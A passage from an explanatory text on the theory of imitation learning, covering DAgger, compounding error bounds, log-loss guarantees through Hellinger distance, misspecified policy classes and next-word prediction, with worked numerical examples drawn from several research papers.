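Ross and Bagnell's first method for training on learner states uses a separate policy for each step. The designer trains a policy for step 1 on the expert's opening moves, runs it for one step and then gives the expert control. The second policy trains on the states the expert faces at step 2, and so on. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use, and later policies can learn from the expert how to recover from earlier errors. However, a robot task with 300 steps needs 300 policies, and the designer can't stop training partway through.

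Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to do this with a single policy:

1. Record expert demonstrations and train a policy on them, as in behaviour cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states. The policy stays in control, so these answers serve only as training data.
4. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to the old ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
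5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The first few policies may be so poor that they reach states no later policy will reach. The designer can therefore let the expert act at some randomly chosen steps in early rounds and reduce the share of these steps towards zero.

Each new policy visits different states, so it isn't obvious that this process ever produces a policy with a low loss on its own states. The proof borrows an idea from online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy, discovers its loss and then chooses again. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of policy π on the states that the policy from round i, πᵢ, visits. The regret after N rounds is

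γ_N = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

The last term, ε_N, is the loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the losses are. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is bounded and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards like a bowl as the policy's parameters change.

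The average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) over the rounds is ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. If the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, the uTε bound then gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

The regret falls roughly as 1/N, so after about uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, uTγ_N is no more than a constant.

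This version of the theorem assumes unlimited rollouts per round. With only a few rollouts per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which means thousands for T = 100 and u = 1, although their experiments used 20. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. Bagnell reports that the last policy is usually good enough in practice, and that the method works well even with learners the theory doesn't cover. But ε_N may be large. According to Bagnell, either DAgger finds a policy that imitates the expert well or the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve.

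The first experiments used video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear model steered a kart using a shrunken screen image, on a track floating in space. With behaviour cloning, the kart fell about three to four times per lap, according to Bagnell. More laps from the human expert didn't help, because they were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixed learned policies into the expert's, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. The model trained with squared loss on continuous steering, so the uTε bound doesn't strictly cover this result, but the experiment shows the value of training on learner states.

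In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy trained by behaviour cloning never learned what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and he often got stuck. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and its policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

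Ross and colleagues also tested handwriting recognition, where the program used its guess for one letter to help read the next. The task cost is the number of wrong letters, so u is at most 1. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised accuracy to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

DAgger changes the states over which training averages the loss, but not the loss itself. The walking robot's harmless mistake at the stone and its fatal one at the bridge still count equally. If no available policy can get both right, the loss gives DAgger no basis for preferring the one that crosses the bridge. Because the loss doesn't measure how much each disagreement adds to the task cost, the bound has to assume that each adds as much as the worst one, which is why u remains in the guarantee. Bagnell suggests replacing the expert's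 preferred action in the training data with an estimate of the expert's cost-to-go.

### When is an interactive expert necessary?

DAgger is also difficult for a human expert, who has to give steering commands to a car that doesn't respond to them. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask when designers can avoid this difficulty. They assume unlimited demonstrations and distinguish three regimes.

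In the easy regime, the set of available policies contains the expert's. Behaviour cloning can then reduce ε to zero, which makes both bounds zero. In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, so some error is unavoidable, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits. The recordings don't show how to recover from such errors, so the designer needs an interactive expert.

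The regime that Spencer and colleagues call Goldilocks lies between these. No policy matches the expert here either, but the expert visits every state now and then. If the learner visits no state more than M times as often as the expert does, a disagreement rate of ε on expert states can be at most Mε on learner states, and the uTε bound becomes uTMε. Behaviour cloning's extra cost is therefore at most the smaller of uTMε and T²ε. With T = 100, u = 1, M = 5 and ε = 0.001, uTMε is 0.5 and T²ε is 10, so the extra cost is at most 0.5.

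Their method for this regime, ALICE, needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how much more often the learner visits each state than the expert does. It then weights the demonstrations in proportion and retrains the policy. With exact weights, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the weighted loss. If the estimates are off by γ on average, the bound becomes uT(ε + γ). Like DAgger, this version of ALICE corrects the distribution of states, but its bound still contains u.

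Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong in this middle regime. One of their examples is a car whose policy can see its own previous action. Drivers usually repeat their previous action, so it predicts the next one very well. If the expert switches between braking and accelerating twice in 100 steps, a policy that repeats its last action has a 0-1 loss of 0.02 on the recordings. In a rollout that begins with the brake on, the car never moves. De Haan and colleagues had explained such failures as confusion about what causes the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that when the policy can observe everything relevant, enough varied data and a rich enough set of policies would remove the problem. They see it as another case of covariate shift, although they accept the causal explanation where something relevant is hidden.

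They then looked for these problems in standard benchmarks and mostly failed to find them. They trained an expert for each of seven simulated control tasks by reinforcement learning, and cloned it from 25 demonstrations. These are the average rewards over seven training runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 |
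| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

The largest shortfall among the four walking and running tasks is 20%, on Ant, where scores also varied widely. Some earlier papers had reported poor results for behaviour cloning on such benchmarks. When Spencer and colleagues repeated those experiments with better optimisation and different kinds of model, cloning did reasonably well. Beating a poorly trained clone on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a new method can deal with compounding error. Spencer and colleagues ask for benchmarks on which the learner can't copy the expert exactly but the demonstrations still cover the states the learner will reach.

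Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime, where ε can reach zero. The rewards alone don't establish this, since a clone can also score well when its errors do little harm in the task. Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have continuous actions, so even a good clone almost never matches the expert exactly. Its 0-1 loss is therefore close to 1, and the T²ε bound is close to T², far above the maximum task cost of a run. Yet the clones walk and run nearly as well as their experts.

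## Why does the logarithmic loss carry a stronger guarantee?

The T²ε and uTε bounds depend on an error rate but don't specify how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate. Foster and colleagues bound task cost in terms of the number of demonstrations, for policies trained with log loss. They work mainly in the realisable case, where the set Π of available policies contains the expert's, and write |Π| for the number of policies in the set. The total cost of a run lies between 0 and R. If only success or failure counts, R is 1 however long the run is, and if every step can cost up to 1, R is T. For a deterministic expert, their bound is proportional to R, whereas the older theory gave one proportional to RT.

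### Log loss scores whole runs

Write τ for a run, meaning all its states and actions. With policy π in control, its probability is

P_π(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_T | s_T),

where p describes how the world chooses the first state and each next one. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln P_π(τ) = Σₜ [−ln π(aₜ | sₜ)] + terms that do not depend on π.

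A policy's total log loss on a run is the negative log of the probability that it reproduces all the expert's actions in that run. The policy with the lowest log loss therefore makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Statisticians call choosing a policy this way maximum likelihood. If a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, its log loss is about 0.01 per step and 1 per run, and it reproduces all 100 actions with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

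Maximum likelihood has a standard guarantee, which uses the Hellinger distance between two distributions. Its square is

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

D² is 0 if P and Q are the same and 2 if no run is possible under both. Suppose an expert always produces the same run, and a policy reproduces it with probability 0.9. That run adds (1 − √0.9)², about 0.003, to D². The expert never produces the policy's other runs, so they add their total probability, 0.1, and D² is about 0.103.

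With n demonstrations, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, take any policy at squared distance D² from the expert and divide its probability for a demonstration by the expert's. The square root of this ratio averages 1 − D²/2. Demonstrations are independent, so over n of them the product of the square roots averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The policy can match or beat the expert's log loss only if the product is at least 1, and the chance of that is no greater than the average. If D² is above 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, this chance is below δ/|Π|, and adding it up over every such policy gives less than δ. The horizon never enters, because each run counts as one observation whatever its length.

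### From distance between runs to task cost

Let α be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues get from D² to the task cost in three steps:

1. The extra task cost is at most Rα, by the same side-by-side comparison of runs as in the proof of the T²ε bound.
2. α is the same on expert runs as on learner runs. The probability of agreement throughout is 1 − α = Σ_τ w(τ) Πₜ π*(aₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ), where w(τ) collects the world's probabilities and the last factors multiply over the steps. Swapping π and π* changes nothing.
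3. α is at most 4D². A deterministic expert never produces a run that contains a disagreement, so each such run adds its full probability under the learner to D². Together they add α. (This simple count even gives α ≤ D², so the factor of 4 is generous.)

Errors do not compound in the bound because α is symmetric. The policy that drifts onto the verge in one run out of ten disagrees with the expert 100 times more often per step on learner states than on expert states, but the share of runs with a disagreement is 0.1 in both cases.

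Putting the steps together gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose a run of 100 steps either succeeds or fails, so R = 1, with a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 17.5 and the bound is 0.14, so the policy fails at most 14 percentage points more often than the expert. The older bound, RT ln(|Π|/δ)/n, is about 1.7 even with a leading constant of 1, which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.14 would take about 12,000 demonstrations, or 120,000 if the runs had 1,000 steps.

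The new bound still doesn't account for the consequences of disagreeing with the expert. The walking robot's policies A and B each disagree with the expert once in every run, so α is 1 for both, although only B falls. The bound can't be improved much without knowledge of the task cost. Foster and colleagues prove that for any learned policy and any expert there is some cost, possibly one that depends on the run's history, for which the gap is at least RD²/6.

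### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

If every policy in Π is deterministic, the logarithmic loss has the same guarantee as the 0-1 loss. Such a policy gives each action a probability of 1 or 0, so its log loss is zero if it matches every recorded action and infinite otherwise. The expert is in Π, so at least one policy matches them all. The policies that minimize the log loss are therefore the same ones that minimize the 0-1 loss.

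Foster and colleagues confirm that the 0-1 loss also has a bound of order R ln(|Π|/δ)/n in this case. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction α of expert runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nα). So with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy with α above ln(|Π|/δ)/n matches them all. In the example with a million policies, this limit is 0.017, which is lower than the 0.14 for log loss only because the constants are smaller.

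The improvement comes from counting runs instead of steps. If ε is the disagreement rate per step on expert states, then ε ≤ α ≤ Tε. ε equals α only if the policy errs at every step of any run in which it errs, and α equals Tε only if it never errs more than once in a run. The older argument bounds ε as if the first condition held, then multiplies by T as if the second did. No policy that makes errors can meet both conditions when runs have more than one step.

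Rajaraman and colleagues had already measured error over whole runs, using a 0-1 loss that counts a sequence of T actions as wrong if any action in it is wrong. Their expert scores each action with a weighted sum of d known features, using the same weights at every step, and takes the action with the highest score. If the learner gets a fraction γ of the sequences wrong, its extra cost is at most Tγ, and N demonstrations reduce this to order dT/N, ignoring logarithms. Foster and colleagues extend the result to any finite set of policies, to stochastic experts, and to the logarithmic loss, which people use for training in practice.

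Log loss also does not remove the T² by itself. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies the policy that minimises log loss when each step has its own table of states and actions. When the expert is deterministic, this policy has zero 0-1 loss on the demonstrations, but its worst-case extra cost is still of order |S|T²/N.

For a deterministic expert, the apparent advantage of log loss when training stops short of the minimum largely disappears once both losses are measured in the same units. Foster and colleagues show that an excess ε in the 0-1 loss can add RTε to the task cost, while an excess ε in the log loss adds only about Rε. But they average the 0-1 loss over the steps and sum the log loss over the run. In a task of 100 steps, an excess log loss of 0.001 per step is 0.1 per run, which can add on the order of 0.1R to the task cost. An excess 0-1 loss of 0.001 per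 step is likewise 0.1 disagreements per run, so α is at most 0.1.

The remaining advantages of log loss are practical. It changes smoothly with a network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce it, whereas a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change the 0-1 loss. Training with log loss can also make a policy match the action probabilities of an expert that acts randomly.

### Sharing one policy across all steps

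The bound can still depend on the horizon, because |Π| can grow with the number of steps. In a task with 10 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. With R = 1, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.085 for the smaller set and 5.6 for the larger one.

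When the steps share nothing, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T. Leaving out constants and δ, and writing Π₁ for the largest set of rules available at any one step, the bounds for a deterministic expert are:

| Task cost | One policy shared by all steps | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per run | ln\|Π\|/n | T ln\|Π₁\|/n |
| At most 1 per step | T ln\|Π\|/n | T² ln\|Π₁\|/n |

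The bottom right entry agrees with the quadratic lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, so the two theories don't conflict. In practice, though, most policies share weights across steps, so what a robot's network or a language model learns from step 3 can help at step 80. For sets with infinitely many policies, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to closely approximate all the others. If the policy's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d features, with the same weights at every step, the bound on D² grows only logarithmically with T.

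A learner that knows how the world responds to actions can do better than T² even without sharing, but not by minimizing log loss. All deterministic policies that copy the recorded actions have the same likelihood, whatever they do in unrecorded states, so maximum likelihood does not favor those that return to recorded states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proposes MIMIC-MD, which splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that occurs in the first half. For the remaining states, it computes where different actions would lead and chooses those that make runs through such states resemble the corresponding runs in the second half. The worst-case extra cost falls to order |S|T^(3/2)/N, which at T = 100 is a tenth of |S|T²/N.

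### What can an interactive expert add?

With a shared policy, there are tasks in which even an interactive expert can't improve on the bound. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task that has two states and two candidate policies. For example, suppose it snows in about one run out of 56n, and the snow lasts for the whole run. There are two ways to drive on snow; the expert uses one of them, and the other costs 1 per step. A learner with n runs will probably see no snow, whether it watches the expert or drives with the expert beside it. It then has to guess how to drive on snow, and its expected extra cost is of order T/n. Interaction doesn't help here, even though recoverability is as good as it could be (u = 1), because the learner can't affect whether it snows.

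On particular tasks, however, interaction with the expert can help. Suppose a snowy test track is open all year and the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits the track and asks the expert what to do settles the question within a few runs. DAgger would not, since it runs only policies from Π or mixtures of them, and none of those visits the track. In another example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and the second action can repair any damage. Learning from recordings then requires learning the complicated rule, while DAgger can succeed by learning only the repair.

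Interaction also helps when each step has its own rule. Foster and colleagues give a version of DAgger with log loss whose bound replaces R with u, up to a logarithmic factor. This replacement gives no improvement if mistakes are irreversible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in that case |S|T²/N is the best possible order, even for a learner that can consult the expert throughout.

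### Experts who act at random

The probability of disagreement is no use for a stochastic expert. Two copies of a driver who passes the tree on a random side disagree half the time, although they are the same policy. Foster and colleagues instead work with D² directly and measure how much the expert's random choices matter to the task:

σ² = Σₜ E_π*[ (Q^π*(sₜ, aₜ) − Q^π*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)))² ].

At the tree σ² is 0, because both sides are equally safe. The extra cost of the policy with the lowest log loss is then, up to constants, at most

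√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

If σ² is 0, only the second term is left, which is the deterministic bound with an extra ln(n). Otherwise the square-root term dominates once n is large, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. For example, suppose an expert takes a risk in 10% of runs, and each time it adds 1 to the task cost, which makes σ² equal to 0.09. In 1,000 demonstrations, the observed frequency is typically off by about one percentage point, and the task cost of a policy that copies it is off by the same amount. Reducing the error to half a point takes about 4,000 demonstrations.

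Since σ² is at most R², the bound still has no explicit dependence on T when R is 1. With costs of up to 1 per step, σ² can be as large as T², and then even a shared policy needs on the order of T² demonstrations. If no single action can change the expected total cost by more than a fixed amount, σ² and the number of demonstrations grow only in proportion to T.

No other loss could avoid the slower rate on every task. Foster and colleagues construct tasks in which any method, with or without an interactive expert, has at least a one-in-eight chance of an extra cost of order √(σ²/n). *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds the same dependence on σ² for a learner that can also practise in the environment. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a rate of |S|T² ln(N)/N for stochastic experts, which looks faster in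 N. But that rate is for an average over all the sets of demonstrations the learner might have received, so a set with too many risky actions can cancel one with too few. A designer has only one set and can't rely on this cancellation.

These results compare the learner with the expert who made the recordings, mistakes included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a stricter goal, where noise replaces each of the expert's actions with probability η and the learner has to do as well as the expert would without the noise. Learning from recordings can then require a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−T), even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. The share of demonstrations with no corrupted action is (1 − η)^T, which is about one in 170 for η = 0.05 and T = 100. If the noisy expert instead labels the states that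 the learner reaches, the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with T.

Sriraman and colleagues tested both approaches on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school math word problems. Their interactive method roughly matched learning from recordings when there was little noise. It did much better when noise corrupted 20% of the addition steps, or when the expert model sampled its words far more randomly than usual.

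### Experiments with longer runs

To check the predictions about the horizon, Foster and colleagues used log loss to train clones with the same network design as the experts. In two tasks they varied T from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged about 1. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks, the gap between clone and expert shrank with more demonstrations but hardly depended on T. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the gap shrank slightly as T grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

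Both results fit the theory for shared policies and a fixed R, but they don't show that log loss is better. Squared loss did about as well on Walker2d, where the policy is Gaussian and the two losses are nearly the same, and in a simple game of steering a car between obstacles. On BeamRider, training with squared loss failed altogether, which Foster and colleagues attribute to numerical problems or poor settings. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover Walker2d, because a Gaussian policy never matches a continuous action exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither 0-1 loss nor log loss is adequate for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

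The language experiment was less favourable. A small transformer had to complete strings of three types of brackets, closing each in the right order, and a run succeeded only if the whole string was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the clone fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer strings need a more complex policy and therefore a larger Π. They show that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights rose steeply with T, but rose much less in the car game, where the gap grew only slightly. The explanation is plausible, but this measure is only a rough proxy for ln|Π|.

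Foster and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large language models. Training a model to predict the next word is behaviour cloning with log loss, and if a grader marks each answer right or wrong, R is 1. Their analysis suggests that growing errors over long texts are more likely to come from the difficulty of making D² small, for instance because of the network's design or training, than from a fundamental limit of next-word prediction, as some researchers had suspected. A designer can't determine how small D² will be by counting policies. A network with only a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 million, and with R = 1 the bound stays above 1 until there are nearly 90 million demonstrations.

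## What happens when no available policy can copy the expert?

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss assumes that the expert's policy is one of those the learner can choose. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give reasons why it may not be. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at a junction. A humanoid robot has different limbs from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing and wear.

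### Two ways round a pond

An expert walks to a bench on the far side of a round pond, always clockwise, in 100 steps. Stepping into the water has a task cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The learner has only two available policies. Policy A walks anticlockwise, also in 100 steps, and never steps into the water. Policy B walks clockwise like the expert but steps into the water once, at a narrow point where it can't place its feet precisely enough.

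Policy A disagrees with the expert at every step, so its 0-1 loss is 1. Policy B disagrees at one step in 100, which gives it a loss of 0.01. Training therefore selects B, even though B has a task cost of 1 and A has a task cost of 0. More demonstrations would not change the choice, and DAgger would not change it either if the expert's answer at every point on A's route is to turn round and walk clockwise.

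In the bridge example, the two policies had the same loss, so training could select either one. Here the worse policy, B, has the lower loss, so training selects it. An exact copy of the expert would have zero loss and be selected instead, but without one, training ranks imperfect policies by how often they agree with the expert. The uTε bound still holds but doesn't help identify the better policy. With u = 1, it limits the extra cost to 1 for B, which is B's actual extra cost, and to 100 for A, whose actual extra cost is 0.

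### Convex losses in a restricted set of policies

In the pond example, the designer minimised the 0-1 loss directly. This is usually too hard in practice, so training minimises a smoother loss instead, which can result in yet another policy.

The theory comes from ordinary classification. Each input x has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and the model predicts the sign of its score f(x). The margin, m = y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is right. Common surrogates are convex functions φ(m), such as the log loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). A surrogate is consistent if bringing its average close to the lowest possible value always brings the 0-1 loss close to its lowest possible value too (*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) has the formal definition). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when it is differentiable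 at zero and slopes downwards there (theorem as stated in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, 2025).

If a share p of an input's labels is +1, the expected loss of a score f is pφ(f) + (1 − p)φ(−f), and its slope at f = 0 is (2p − 1)φ′(0). When p is above one half, the slope is negative, so the best score is positive and its sign matches the majority. But this argument treats each input separately, so it applies only to a model that can choose every score freely. In a restricted set of policies, changing the score in one state usually changes it in others.

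Suppose a car steers right when wx is positive and left when it is negative, where x is a sensor reading and w is the policy's only parameter. In 90% of the recorded states, x is 1 and the expert steers right (+1). In the other 10%, x is 20 and the expert steers left (−1). A positive w disagrees with the expert in 10% of states and a negative w disagrees in 90%. At w = 0, the slope of the average surrogate loss is

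φ′(0) × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20) = −1.1 φ′(0),

which is positive for every consistent convex φ. The loss therefore falls as w becomes negative, and training produces the policy that is wrong in 90% of states. The rare states win because their readings are 20 times as large.

*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that training a linear model can fail even when the best possible classifier is linear. For any non-negative surrogate of this kind, there is data on which training finds a direction almost perpendicular to the best one. Combining several noisy labels for each example before training restores consistency.

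Some guarantee is still possible when the set of policies is restricted. Suppose that every score is between −B and B, and that some available model has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the examples. Those exceptions have a hinge loss of at most 1 + B each, so the model with the lowest hinge loss misclassifies at most a share (1 + B)ν. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) uses this argument and shows that no other convex loss has a much better guarantee of this kind. For the car with w = 1, B is 20 and ν is 0.1, so the limit is 2.1, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

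DAgger's theory relies on convex losses. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that DAgger can't in general work with the 0-1 loss directly if it has to use one available policy in each round. For example, suppose the only policies are "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the first step, and at every later step goes the opposite way to the learner's first turn. With T = 100 steps, each policy disagrees with the expert on at least 99 of the 100 states it visits. Yet whichever policies the learner has run, one of the two disagrees with the expert on at most half of all the states visited so far. The average regret therefore never falls below 0.49, however many rounds there are.

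Li and Zhang's remedy is to mix the policies, drawing one at random at each step. The loss is then linear in the mixing weights, and standard online methods can bring the regret down to zero. In the example, an even mixture disagrees with the expert half the time. That is better than 99%, but the uTε bound is still 50u, and the mixture switches at random between left and right, which is how the car hit the tree.

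### How log loss multiplies the best available error

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how far a learned policy can fall short of the best available one as runs get longer. Like Foster and colleagues, they measure the gap by D², the squared Hellinger distance over whole runs. If D²_min is the smallest value that any available policy achieves, they look for guarantees of the form

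D² ≤ C · D²_min + (a term that vanishes as demonstrations accumulate).

C is the approximation ratio. In the realisable case D²_min is 0, so C doesn't matter. Otherwise C also affects the bound on task cost, because with a deterministic expert the extra task cost is at most 4R times D².

For log loss, C grows in proportion to T. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with an example of two models, and the version below adds specific numbers. Each request has one right answer, which is a text of 100 words. One request in 1,000 is of a rare kind, 23% are of a common kind, and the rest are easy. Model A makes mistakes only on the rare requests, where it gives each right word a probability of 0.1 and so almost never gets the whole text right. Model B makes mistakes only on the common requests, where it gets the first word wrong with a probability of 0.2 and all the other words right.

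| | Texts with an error | Average log loss per text | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| Model B | 4.6% | 0.05 | 0.049 |

Training with log loss selects B, which makes errors in 46 times as many texts as A. B's D² is about 24 times the best available, so C is at least 24 here. This happens because A's log loss on a rare request is 2.3 per word, or 230 for the whole text, although the text can only be wrong once. With texts of 200 words, this loss would double to 460, and log loss could still select a model with twice B's error rate over A.

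B's wrong first word doesn't cause further mistakes, so this growth is not the compounding error of the road with the verge. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) likewise finds that training with log loss can multiply the best available error by a factor of order T without one mistake causing another, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on C. If the expert never gives an action more than W times the probability that an available policy gives it (W is 10 in the example), C is at most of order T ln(W)/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Without such a W, C can be infinite, because a policy that gives zero probability to one right word has infinite log loss even if that word comes up in only one text in a million.

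Two modifications reduce these factors. To remove 1/δ, the designer trains several policies on separate parts of the data and compares them on the rest. To replace W, the designer needs an expert whose probabilities are known, such as a large model that a smaller one is learning to copy, and mixes a small share λ of them into the loss:

−ln[ (1 − λ) π(a | s) + λ π*(a | s) ].

The factor T remains in both cases.

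### Can another method avoid the growth?

Changing the per-step loss doesn't help in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task in which the policy has a separate rule for each step, and every method that fits these rules one after another has a C of at least order T, even with unlimited data. This includes methods that minimize any loss summed over the steps, such as 0-1 or squared loss, and Ross and Bagnell's interactive method, which trains a new policy for each step. All these methods choose the rule for an early step without considering what the expert does later.

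It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In the construction, D²_min is 2^(−T), which is about 10^(−30) for T = 100, so even 100 times that is negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a stronger example exists.

A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant by comparing policies over whole runs. For two policies π and π′ and one demonstration, let x be the probability that π gives to all the expert's actions in the run, divided by the probability that π′ gives to them. The score of π against π′ on this run is

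τ(x) = (1 − √x)/(1 + √x).

This score is 0 if both policies make the run equally likely. It approaches 1 as π makes the run much less likely than π′ does, and −1 in the opposite case. The ρ-estimator adds up the scores over all demonstrations and chooses the policy whose highest total against any other policy is lowest. A rare request now adds at most 1 to model A's total instead of 230. Rare requests contribute 0.001 to A's average score against B and common ones contribute −0.013, so the estimator correctly chooses A.

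The ρ-estimator needs only recordings, since the probabilities of how the world responds cancel in x. It is quick to compute for a handful of policies, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it to compare the separately trained policies in their first modification. But it is impractical for a large neural network, because the designer would have to search for the best policy and its toughest rival at the same time, with a loss that multiplies T ratios together.

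Some of this difficulty seems unavoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues consider simple language models that compute each word's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. In the realisable case, training these models with log loss is fast and accurate. In the misspecified case, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C constant, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. The problem is to find a hidden set of positions from random bit strings, each labelled by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, when some of the labels are wrong. The proof also rules out some slowly growing values of C, but not √T, and it doesn't apply if the learner can see the expert's probabilities.

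When there are only two possible words, a designer can gain accuracy by using more computing time. The method divides the run into blocks of K steps and fits each block as a whole with a version of the ρ-estimator, which reduces C to order T/K. For T = 1,000 and K = 10, C falls from order 1,000 to order 100, but the bound on computing time is of order e^100, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* gives a factor of order √T, or about 32 at T = 1,000, for learners that must return one of the available models.

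### Next-word prediction

Rohatgi and colleagues' main example is language models, since next-word prediction is behaviour cloning with the length of the text as the horizon. A model of limited size can't represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small model can't fully represent a larger model it learns from.

Misspecification could therefore help explain why errors grow in long outputs, alongside the larger policy sets that Foster and colleagues suspected in their bracket experiment. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some evidence for this from simulated control tasks where the learner sees less than the expert. Its experiments suggest that the error of behaviour cloning depends on the horizon more because of misspecification than because of a shortage of data.

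The theorems are harder to apply to real text. Suppose the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.01 from human writers at each word. Over 1,000 words, the probabilities multiply and D²_min is about 1.99, almost the maximum of 2. The guarantee is then empty for any C, since C can't be less than 1. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this measure of misspecification is meaningful for training on internet text.

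The same problem occurs in the pond example. Neither A nor B ever reproduces the expert's run, so D² is 2 for both. If both policies instead give the expert's actions at least a small probability, the ρ-estimator also chooses B, because B makes the expert's run far more likely. A small language model that can't follow its teacher's proof but could complete a different one is like policy A.

### An expert whose advice doesn't help

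A learner might do better by minimizing task cost directly, with the expert's help. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that can practise the task, observe the costs and ask for the expert's cost-to-go after any action in any state. If the set Π contains the expert and the total cost of a run is at most 1, a method by Ross and Bagnell needs on the order of T² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² practice runs to come within ε of the expert's cost. If Π doesn't contain the expert, the number of runs needed can be exponential in T.

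Li's proof uses a task much like the following maze, with T = 20. The learner makes 19 turns, each left or right. One secret sequence of turns leads to an open exit. Nearly all the others lead to one of about a million locked doors, chosen at random. Each door has two buttons, one of which opens it, and failing to get out costs 1. The expert knows the right button for every door, so it can get out by almost any route. Each available policy follows its own fixed sequence of turns and presses the same button at every door. One of these policies takes the open exit every time, so it is as good as the expert, while nearly all the others get out about half the time.

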